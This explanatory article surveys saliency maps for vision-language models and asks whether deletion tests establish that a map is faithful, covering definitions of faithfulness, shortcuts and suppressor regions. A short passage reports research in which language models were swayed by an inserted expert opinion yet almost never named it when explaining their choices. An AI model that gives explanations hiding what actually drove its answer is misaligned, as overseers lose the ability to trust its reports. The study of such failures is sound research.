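# Do saliency maps checked by deletion tests show how a vision-language model reasons?

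## How saliency maps are made and how deletion tests score them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in return, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. A saliency map gives each pixel or small square of the image a score meant to show how much it mattered for that answer. Researchers use these maps to look for faults that the answer alone would hide, such as a correct reply that depended on the background. The many methods for making saliency maps can give quite different maps for the same answer, so researchers need a way to choose between them. A popular one is the deletion test, in which researchers remove the highest-scoring parts of the image, run the model again, and measure how much less likely the model is to give the same answer.

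### From image to written answer

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the most common VLM design, using the example of a histogram of taxi trips. The question asks which distance customers travelled most, and the answer is "40 km". The model first resizes the image and cuts it into non-overlapping square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. (An image of 448 by 448 pixels then gives 28 × 28 = 784 patches.) A vision transformer, already trained to match images with text, turns each patch into a vector. An adapter then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model accepts. The model also splits the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins the visual and text tokens into one sequence.

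The language model passes this sequence through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head gives every earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adds the weighted average of those positions' contents to the current position. The model then uses the vector that the last layer produces at the end of the sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, say "40", appends it to the sequence, and repeats the procedure to get "km".

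After a few layers of this mixing, a visual token's vector carries information from neighbouring patches and the whole image as well as from its own patch, as Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*. Drawing a token's score on its original patch is therefore an approximation. The answer's later words also depend on its earlier ones, so information from the image can reach "km" through "40".

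### Three families of map

Attention-based maps use the attention heads' weights directly. The simplest version averages the weights from an answer token to each visual token. A variant, attention rollout, multiplies the attention-weight matrices of successive layers to follow information through all the layers. These maps take little extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. But a weight is only a position's share of the weighted average that a head computes. A head can put a large weight on a patch and copy from it a vector that makes no word more likely. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly address this by multiplying each weight by the vector copied from that position and computing how much the product adds directly to the next word's score. They leave out effects that pass through other tokens, and acknowledge that their maps may be less faithful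 than gradient-based or perturbation-based ones.

Gradient-based maps start from a derivative, which measures how much the answer's score would change if a value inside the model changed slightly. Dong and Crisan multiply each attention weight by its gradient, so that a connection scores highly only if it is strong and the answer is sensitive to it. This gives a separate map for every layer and token, and they call interpreting these maps "more of an art than a science". *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) uses a similar product, discards the negative values, and combines heads, layers and answer words into a single map for the whole response. This takes one backward pass through the model for each word.

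Perturbation-based maps need no access to the inside of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a method for image classifiers, run the model on 4,000 to 8,000 copies of an image, each with a different random pattern of dimmed regions. A pixel's importance is the average score over the copies in which it stayed visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

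Here $I$ is the image, $M$ the random mask, $f$ the model's score for the class, and $\lambda$ the pixel. *AnswerMap* (2026), a method that takes much less compute, cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the VLM each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. Each square's score is the "yes" probability of its row times that of its column, so 16 runs are enough to fill a map of 64 squares.

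Deletion tests somewhat favor perturbation-based maps, because both the maps and the tests rely on hiding parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. The way an attention map is built doesn't guarantee that it will do well, so a good result for one is more interesting.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

A deletion test on a map goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole image and record the score of its answer, $s_0$. For a classifier this is the probability of the predicted class.
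2. Rank the patches by the map, highest first.
3. Put a replacement (black, grey, blur or noise) where the top patch was, run the model again, and record $s_1$.
4. Replace the next patch as well, record $s_2$, and carry on until all $n$ patches have gone.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

With equal steps and straight lines between the points, the area is

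$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

For example, an image might have only four patches. Patch A contains the tallest bar of the taxi histogram, B the axis labels, C the title, and D an empty corner. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another ranks them D, C, A, B.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map (A, B, C, D) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
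| Second map (D, C, A, B) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

For the first map the four averages are 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. They sum to 1.1, and a quarter of that is 0.275. A lower area is better, so the first map does better on the test. Both curves start and end at the same scores, because the full image and the empty one are the same for every map. The test therefore compares only the order in which the maps rank the patches. A map with values of 100 for A and 1 for B would get the same result as one with values of 2 and 1. The drop from removing a patch also depends on which patches are already gone. Removing A lowers the score by 0.6 when the rest of the chart is there, and by 0.4 when C and D are missing.

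The insertion test works in reverse, starting from an emptied or heavily blurred image and restoring patches from the highest-scored down. The curve should rise early, so a larger area under it is better. The two tests show the model different images. For example, insertion with the first map begins with patch A alone, an image that never appears in the deletion test on that map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which bring back useful secondary information. The tests can therefore rank maps differently. On captions of everyday photographs, with 15% of the pixels changed, Gong and colleagues' method did better than a rival method, TAM, on deletion (59.45 against 79.33, lower being better) but worse on insertion (14.39 against 23.54, higher being better).

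The deletion test grew out of pixel flipping, in which Bach and colleagues flipped single pixels of black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to regions of colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, "most relevant first", and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the average fall from the original score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

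$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A higher score is better. In the four-patch example, the first map scores 0.58 and the second 0.34, so the first still does better.

Samek and colleagues also ran the test with the squares in random order. Any damage to an image tends to lower the score, so a falling curve means little without the random-order curve for comparison. They tested 5,040 images from each of three collections, and layer-wise relevance propagation did best. This method divides the output score among the pixels by working backwards through the network. Plain gradient maps did worse than random order on one of the collections, which counts in the test's favour because it shows that a good-looking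 map can fail.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the tests their present names and introduced them as "causal metrics". Until then, researchers had mostly checked whether a map fell on the object that people had outlined. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognise a car by the road underneath it. A map that highlights the road would then be right about the classifier but score poorly against human outlines. They reasoned that the deletion metric avoids this problem because "the removal of the 'cause' will force the base model to change its decision". *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) recounts one of their examples, in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the classification. The average differences between methods were modest. On a standard network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method.

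### Scoring an answer of several words

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so the score of "car" is there to read after every deletion. A VLM that loses part of the image may write a different sentence altogether. Most researchers deal with this by fixed-answer scoring. They keep the answer that the model gave for the intact image, feed it back in with the damaged image, and measure how probable each of its words still is. RISE already contained an early form of this for captions. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $q$, the usual score is the mean log-likelihood

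$$\ell(I') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, q, I')$$

where $I'$ is the damaged image. The earlier words stay in place even when the model would no longer have written them. In the taxi example, "km" remains likely after "40" however much of the chart has gone, and its steadiness dilutes the drop for "40". Liang and colleagues avoid some of this dilution by scoring single words that name objects. With 30% of the image deleted according to their map, the log-probability of such a word fell by 2.40 on average in one small VLM, against 2.18 for the best earlier map. In plain probabilities, that is a division by about eleven instead of about nine.

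Fixed-answer scoring detects small losses of support for an answer long before the answer changes, but it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. *AnswerMap* deletes the highest-ranked eighth of the image, asks the question again, and counts how many correct answers change. This result is easier to interpret but less precise.

Answers also differ in how likely they were to begin with, so Shen rescales the scores:

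$$N(I') = \frac{\ell(I')-\ell(I_0)}{\ell(I)-\ell(I_0)}$$

The normalised score is 1 for the intact image $I$ and 0 for a blurred copy $I_0$. If the mean log-likelihood is −0.2 for the intact image, −2.2 for the blurred one and −0.7 after some deletions, the score after those deletions is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Normalising makes scores comparable across answers, but it hides how much the image mattered to each answer. If the full gap is 2.0, a fall from 1 to 0.6 is a loss of 0.8 in log-likelihood, which cuts the typical word's probability by more than half. If the gap is only 0.1 because the model could nearly guess the answer from the question, the same fall lowers that probability by about 4%.

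Researchers also stop deleting early. Shen reports the area for the first 5, 15 and 30% of patches, where the maps differ most, and Liang and colleagues use 10, 20 and 30%. Another reason to stop early is that the more of an image is removed, the less it resembles anything the model was trained on, so Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, cap deletion at 15% of the pixels.

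Shen ran this protocol on a VLM with 32 billion parameters, using questions about photographs on which people had marked the regions they needed to answer them. At the 30% budget, GLIMPSE had a deletion area of 0.617, against 0.723 for plain attention averaged over the layers and 0.901 for attention rollout. The human maps did better, at 0.589, and also scored best on insertion. Shen treats them as a gold standard that a good explanation should approach. But the people who made those maps knew nothing about this model, and their maps still came first in a test of faithfulness to it. Knowing where the evidence for the answer lies in the picture seems to be enough for an excellent score, at least when the model is competent.

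### From a falling score to a faithful map

In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, a paper for the IEEE VIS 2026 visualization conference, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) use saliency maps and a deletion test to study how VLMs interpret charts. They do so because people increasingly use these models for analytical work that requires reliable reasoning. For each token of the answer, they aggregate the language model's attention to the visual tokens across all heads and layers, and lay the result over the grid of patches. The method is fast and needs no gradients. They then apply a deletion metric, which they say "validates the causal faithfulness of our saliency maps to the model's behavior".

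Such a map is built from attention weights, so no test is needed to establish that it shows where the attention went. The deletion metric has to support the further inference that the answer depended on those regions. Others make the same inference. Shen treats a fast fall on deletion and a fast recovery on insertion as signs that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal influence on the prediction. Gong and colleagues, who reuse the 5, 15 and 30% budgets, interpret their scores in almost the same way.

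Attention maps' results in deletion tests vary a good deal. *AnswerMap* tested a VLM's attention at the single layer that had best located objects in a separate trial. On questions about text in photographs, deleting the map's top region changed 18.8% of the correct answers, against 8.2% for a random region of the same size. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the figures were 3.0% for attention and 4.5% for random, so the map did no better than chance. This does not contradict the result of Hutchinson and colleagues, who combine all layers and study charts rather than photographs. It does mean that success on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

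Even if the deletion curve for charts fell steeply, and much faster than with random deletion, it would show only that the model's support for its original answer drops quickly when patches are removed in the order the map gives. "Causal faithfulness" is a stronger claim, and an account of how the model reasons about a chart is stronger still. Inferring either from the curve requires further assumptions about the model, the image and the effects of deleting patches.

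## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers use "faithful" for several properties of an explanation. A deletion test measures some of these fairly directly and can't measure others at all, so whether a deletion curve can show that a saliency map is faithful depends on which property the word refers to.

### Accuracy about the model and agreement with people

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on language-processing systems, gives a widely cited definition. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. For example, a developer could train a second network to write justifications in the style of human ones, but nothing in that training would make the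 text reflect what the original model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They derive strict rules for evaluating explanations from this. People shouldn't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Regions that humans mark as "correct" can't be the standard either, since a good method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Nor does an explanation count as faithful because it helps users make better decisions. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions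 with these highlights, even though every one of them misdescribes the model. By these rules, the human maps that scored best on Shen's deletion test can't be a gold standard for faithfulness.

The definition leaves "reasoning process" unexplained. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed account of it, so they looked at how researchers tested for faithfulness and identified three assumptions behind the tests:

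- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

Deletion tests rely on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The taxi histogram violates this assumption, because the effect of removing the tallest bar depended on what else had been removed.

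Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Researchers kept declaring methods unfaithful after finding a counterexample. But an explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always diverge from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. This fits the deletion results for attention maps, which beat random deletion on one set of questions but not on another. However, they leave it to others to find a formal measure of the degree of faithfulness, so their argument doesn't show that a deletion area of 0.6, for example, measures it.

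Later that year, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement itself "vague and incomplete". They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could encode its own answer in the pattern of words it selects, for example by choosing words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for the other. They trained a classifier on the positions of the selected words alone, and for one system it recovered the decision on 69% of film reviews, where guessing would get 50%. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the definition rules it out. Their revised definition requires accurate information about what caused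 the decision, and they add that the explanation should work in the way its readers assume. Someone who sees an umbrella highlighted on a heatmap will assume that the model recognised an umbrella, although the map contains only numbers.

### Behaviour and mechanism

An explanation can give causal information about a model's behaviour or its internals. It is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when the input changes, and mechanistically faithful if it correctly describes the internal computation that produced the output.

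Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave an early statement of the behavioural view for images. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts a model's response to certain inputs, and measure its faithfulness by its expected prediction error. For example, the rule "it answers 'robin' exactly when the picture shows a robin" has the same error rate as the classifier it explains. They distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it, and mainly study the first.

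Even within the behavioural view there are several things to predict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight existing measures in a common form and sort them by the claim that each one tests. Deletion-type measures test whether disturbing the marked parts lowers the score. Insertion-type measures test whether the marked parts are enough to keep it high. A more demanding kind tests whether the map's numbers predict the size of each change, as in explanation infidelity:

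$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the map, $I$ is the change made to the input $x$, and $s$ is the model's score. Lower values of the measure are better. A map with badly wrong values can still pass a deletion test if it ranks the parts of the input correctly.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures of these kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they don't attribute this to measurement error. A highlighted region may mean that the answer depends on that region or that the region is enough for the answer, and the highlight doesn't show which. A researcher who chooses a measure is therefore choosing which claim to test, and has to justify that choice by what the explanation is for.

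All eight measures compare outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such comparisons can't establish faithfulness. They study explanations that language models write for their own answers. A typical test edits the question and checks whether the new answer fits the earlier explanation. They point out that a model trained to imitate both answers and explanations might produce them by separate internal routes, which needn't even share parameters, and the two could still agree. The tests therefore establish self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also ran existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests for the same models and data.

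A deletion test compares the model's behaviour with a saliency map computed by an outside procedure, not with the model's own explanation, so "self-consistency" isn't quite the right name for what it measures. But the main step of the argument still applies, because the test checks only how the answer's score responds to a changed image, even when the procedure uses attention weights from inside the network.

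In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions prefaced with a sentence saying that an expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then explained their choices, three of the four tested attributed the choice to the sentence in at most 1.8% of cases. This is a clear behavioural failure, but it leaves open whether the computation behind the explanation used the expert's opinion without naming it or did not use it at all.

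Examining a model's internal state can also produce misleading evidence. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal state that tracked which option the expert had named, and editing the state along it shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence about mechanism had nothing to do with the expert.

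### An umbrella on a beach

Suppose a VLM has to name the object in the middle of a beach photograph, which is an umbrella. It answers "umbrella" with probability 0.90. The probability is still 0.86 when the umbrella is blanked out, but it falls to 0.25 when everything except the umbrella is blanked out, so the model says "umbrella" because of the beach. A saliency map that gives the umbrella a score of 0.70 and the beach 0.05 is therefore not a faithful explanation of the answer.

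| Definition | Map that marks the umbrella | Map that marks the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Satisfies it | Fails |
| The score falls when the marked part goes | Fails (0.90 to 0.86) | Satisfies it (0.90 to 0.25) |
| The score holds when only the marked part stays | Fails (0.25) | Satisfies it (0.86) |
| Correct account of the internal computation | Fails | These scores can't settle it |

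The umbrella map also does poorly on infidelity, because it predicts a drop of 0.70 from removing the umbrella and the actual drop is 0.04, a squared error of about 0.44. If the map shows attention weights, it may still accurately record where the attention went. It would then describe a real part of the computation that contributed almost nothing to the answer.

The beach map looks wrong, but it correctly shows which parts of the image affect the model's answer. Different computations can produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the map whether the model recognised a seaside scene and named something that belongs there, or reacted to the texture of sand.

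Some researchers define a faithful map as one that is both plausible and accurate about the model's behaviour. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of medical VLMs, counts a heatmap as faithful only if it overlaps expert-marked regions better than control boxes do and its high-scoring patches causally affect the model's output. Every VLM in the audit failed at least one of the checks, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. A hospital might reasonably want both properties before it buys a system, but the combined standard judges the model and the map together. A map that correctly showed a model relying on the wrong part of an X-ray would count as unfaithful, even though finding such faults is a main reason for making maps.

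### Plausible maps and accurate maps in practice

Shen makes the same complaint about scoring maps by their agreement with people, which can "over-penalize" a map that follows the model's hallucinations instead of the true evidence. In one example, a VLM is asked which sex uses a restroom. The correct answer is male, but the VLM answers unisex, and the map highlights the sinks and not the urinal. If the model did rely on the sinks, the map is faithful, but comparing it with human attention would lower its score for highlighting them.

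Shen's results also show that plausibility can improve with almost no gain on deletion. Plain attention had almost no rank correlation with the human maps (0.015), while an older method that combines attention with gradients reached 0.171 when restricted to the last 12 layers. At the 30% budget, their deletion areas were 0.723 and 0.719. Such a mismatch matters more once researchers start training models towards approved maps, as Gong and colleagues do with a reward for alignment.

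For a direct comparison of people and models, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, removed whole objects from photographs. They took 307 scenes and used an image generator to make 1,306 edited copies, each without one object or group of objects. Nineteen VLMs described every picture five times. So did 227 people, about ten for each picture, with nobody seeing two versions of a scene, which gave 16,289 usable descriptions. The importance of an object $o$ is the average change in meaning when it disappears:

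$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k}\cos\left(\mathcal{E}(d_j), \mathcal{E}(d'_k)\right)$$

The $d_j$ are the $N$ descriptions of the original, the $d'_k$ those of the edited copy, and $\mathcal{E}$ turns a description into a vector that represents its meaning.

The models' most important object matched people's in 57 to 65% of scenes, and a separate group of people matched it in 73%. On the full ranking of objects, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the models scored 0.37 to 0.51 and people scored 0.58. Compared with people's descriptions, the models' depended more on large, central and eye-catching objects and less on the people in the scene. When a fishing rod was removed from one photograph, people described "a bunch of trash" instead of "fishing equipment". None of the 19 models matched people on the most important object in that photograph, and a larger white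 bird affected the models' descriptions more than the rod did. A map that ranked the bird highest would be accurate about the models but would look like a mistake. The gap between models and people is moderate, however, and people matched each other in 73% of scenes, so plausibility is a loose standard.

Wen and colleagues also compared these removal scores with attention maps from one small VLM. The average rank correlation was −0.34 for raw attention and −0.30 for Grad-CAM. They call these correlations remarkably low, but taken literally, the negative values mean the rankings are partly reversed. One caption in the paper defines the importance score as the similarity itself instead of one minus the similarity, so the sign needs checking before anyone relies on it.

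### Proposals for models with several inputs

A VLM can also answer from the text alone, and a saliency map of the image cannot show that. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap covers the lungs and a text highlight falls on "cough". Both look sensible, but the model may have used only the word "cough".

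Agarwal proposes three conditions. The one on modality influence compares two effects of replacing an input $m$, such as the image, with a blank. If $\Delta f_m$ is the change in the output and $\Delta E_m$ the change in the explanation for that input, there must be constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$ such that

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

If removing the image changes the answer sharply, the explanation has to change as well. Agarwal also wants this condition to expose the pneumonia shortcut, where blanking the X-ray doesn't change the answer and the explanation should show that the model didn't use the image. The inequality doesn't do this, because when $\Delta f_m = 0$ the right-hand side is zero or negative and every heatmap satisfies it. It would also need an upper bound and a limit on $\beta_m$, since any score with a fixed range satisfies the condition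 when $\beta_m$ is large enough.

Synergistic faithfulness requires the output to stay close to the original when only the highlighted parts of an input remain, and to change substantially when only those parts go:

$$|f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{keep}})| \le \epsilon_m^{\text{keep}}, \qquad |f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{remove}})| \ge \epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}$$

Unified stability requires that the explanations for all the inputs stay nearly the same when one input changes slightly, such as when a word in the question is replaced with a synonym. A map that always marks the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable, so stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Agarwal defines faithfulness mechanistically, as reflecting the model's actual computational reasoning, but the proposed tests are behavioural when the explanation is a heatmap. They would test the mechanism only if the explanation named internal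 components and the researcher intervened on them.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, deliberately study only behaviour, citing Parcalabescu and Frank. They asked ten vision-language models to predict how they would answer given different inputs, then supplied those inputs. For instance, a model names a film's genres from its plot summary. It also predicts which genres it would name if it had the poster too, and says whether the summary is enough. The researchers then add the poster. A prediction is faithful if it matches what the model does, even if the model is wrong about the film.

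| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Function parity, as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow in a graph, as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of three cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

These are medians over the models and over which input was missing. Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 combinations, and in the other two no answer changed. On the film task, when a model flagged its information as insufficient, the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But the models had flagged only 13.9% of the answers that changed. Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which allowed the models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Without that hint, the predicted change on films rose from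 10.3% to 32.0% in two models, but most of the gaps remained.

The driving task is a useful comparison because the camera views needed for each correct answer are known. When a model's own account singled out one set of cameras, it was the right set 97.3% of the time. When only one set was enough to reproduce the model's full answer, it was the right set 86.9% of the time. The models' accounts therefore followed the evidence in the scene more closely than their answers did. The test had only 55 questions, but this is the pattern to expect from explanations that are more plausible than faithful.

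### How much a map should promise

One can argue that behavioural faithfulness is all anyone should ask of a saliency map. A map has one number per patch, which can't represent an order of steps or a comparison between two bars, so it can't describe a computation, truly or falsely. It can show which parts of a picture an answer depends on, which helps someone who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on the lungs or on a label in the corner of the X-ray. Anyone can check this by changing the picture, even on commercial models whose internals are closed. This is close to Fong and Vedaldi's position, and Shanklin and colleagues' analysis partly supports it, because once a researcher has interpreted the map as a specific claim, that claim is either right or wrong.

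Critics can reply that this leaves out the "reasoning process" named in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and Parcalabescu and Frank won't call an explanation faithful without a look inside the model. In the taxi example, a model that reasons to "40 km" would compare the bars, choose the tallest, follow it down to the axis and read the number. Another model might have learned to report whichever axis label sits under the largest block of colour. Deleting the tallest bar or its label could lower the score equally for both models, so the same map could be behaviourally faithful to both.

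The behavioural view seems right about what saliency maps can do, though its critics seem right about the word "reasoning". Taken literally, Hutchinson and colleagues' phrase, "causal faithfulness" to "the model's behavior", refers only to behaviour. But the mechanistic standard is still unfinished as an alternative. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that even with full access to a model's internals, nobody has settled how much the computations behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

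## Regions that cause an answer and regions that only correlate with it

The common question of whether a VLM is reasoning about a picture or has only picked up a correlation combines two separate questions. The first is whether changing a region of the picture changes the model's output. The second is whether what the region shows correlates with the right answer in the world. The two answers can differ, so there are four possible cases.

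| | Associated with the right answer | Not associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the region changes the output | Evidence or shortcut | Suppressor |
| Changing the region does not change the output | Unused evidence | Irrelevant |

Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The visible edge of the lung is evidence if the model uses it, and a blank corner of the film is irrelevant. A chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let out the trapped air, is a shortcut. Most patients with a drain have had a collapsed lung, but the drain is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. If the model looks only at the drain, the lung's edge is unused evidence. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) lists chest drains among the features that medical models have relied on instead of signs of disease.

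Even a model that makes no mistakes can ignore some of the evidence in an image. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on artificial images in which objects in the centre and objects in the corner each revealed the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy using the ones in the corner and ignoring the ones in the centre.

### Deleting a shortcut

Evidence and shortcuts are both associated with the right answer in the training images, and both affect the output. They differ in why the association exists and whether it will hold in new cases. For example, drains are strongly linked to collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive, but that link is useless for diagnosing a new patient who has no drain yet. A deletion test can't detect this difference. If blanking out the drain cuts the probability of "collapsed lung" from 0.9 to 0.3 in one model, and blanking out the lung's edge does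 the same in another, the two deletion curves look alike.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known shortcut of this kind in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate, but on some horse pictures the older classifier's heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, which nobody had noticed. Removing the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

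The heatmap highlighting the tag correctly passes a deletion test, since the tag did cause the answer. We call the model's reliance on the tag a fault only because we know that source tags have nothing to do with horses. The Ferrari picture helps because it has the tag without a horse, but we need the same kind of knowledge to interpret the result. Pasting in a real horse might also have changed the answer to "horse", and we wouldn't have called that a fault.

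Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading the faces of the people who questioned him, and he could no longer answer when he couldn't see them. Hiding the face worked like a deletion test. It showed that Hans depended on the face, but to conclude that he didn't understand the questions, his examiners also had to know that understanding a question doesn't require seeing the questioner's face.

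### A region that helps without being informative

A suppressor is a region that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps the model interpret another region. Suppose a VLM has to say whether a warning lamp on a control panel is lit. The lamp has a brightness of 3 when lit and 1 when unlit. Glare from sunlight sometimes raises the brightness of both the lamp and the bare panel beside it by 2. The model subtracts the panel's brightness from the lamp's and answers "lit" if the difference is above 2.

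| Lamp | Glare | Lamp region | Panel region | Difference | Difference with the panel blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | No | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lit | Yes | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unlit | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlit | Yes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the four situations are equally common, the panel's brightness has no correlation with whether the lamp is lit, and guessing from the panel alone would be right half the time. The lamp region alone isn't enough either, because a brightness of 3 can mean a lit lamp in shade or an unlit one in glare. The model is always right when it uses both regions. Blacking out the panel changes the model's answer in the last row from "unlit" to "lit", so a deletion test on that picture would count the panel as important.

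Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case. One input is the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the other is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = \eta$. A model with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the signal exactly:

$$x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

They then let the disturbances in the two inputs correlate imperfectly and delete $x_2$ from the best linear model by setting its weight to zero. This increases the model's squared error by $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, where $\alpha$ is the model's weight on $x_1$, $c$ is the correlation between the disturbances, and $s_1$ is the size of the disturbance in $x_1$. Deletion therefore makes the suppressor $x_2$ look important whenever there is any correlation between the disturbances.

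The suppressor can even get the larger weight. If the panel reflected only a third as much glare as the lamp, the model would have to multiply the panel's brightness by three before subtracting it. A plain gradient map would then score the panel three times as high as the lamp.

### Right about the model, misleading about the world

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude from such examples that popular attribution methods can't reliably do what people want from them. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has it if a score above zero always means that the feature is associated with the right answer:

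$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

They argue that people can misread explanations that highlight suppressors. A doctor who sees a map highlighting tissue unrelated to a disease may reject a good model that was only correcting for that tissue. In hiring, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex might mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it is removing the attribute's influence from other information. They expect suppressors to be common, and suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly hide other objects as examples in images. They also list pixel flipping, the ancestor of the deletion test, among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, so a deletion test can't reveal when a map makes the same mistake.

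Haufe and colleagues raise a further difficulty with calling a region "causal". When a model removes a suppressor completely, changing the suppressor in the world does not change the output. If a cloud covers the sun, the lamp and the panel both lose 2 and their difference stays the same. Blacking out only the panel does change the difference, because it breaks the link between the two regions. The panel's effect on the answer therefore depends on how the panel is changed, and a deletion test measures only the effect of blacking it out.

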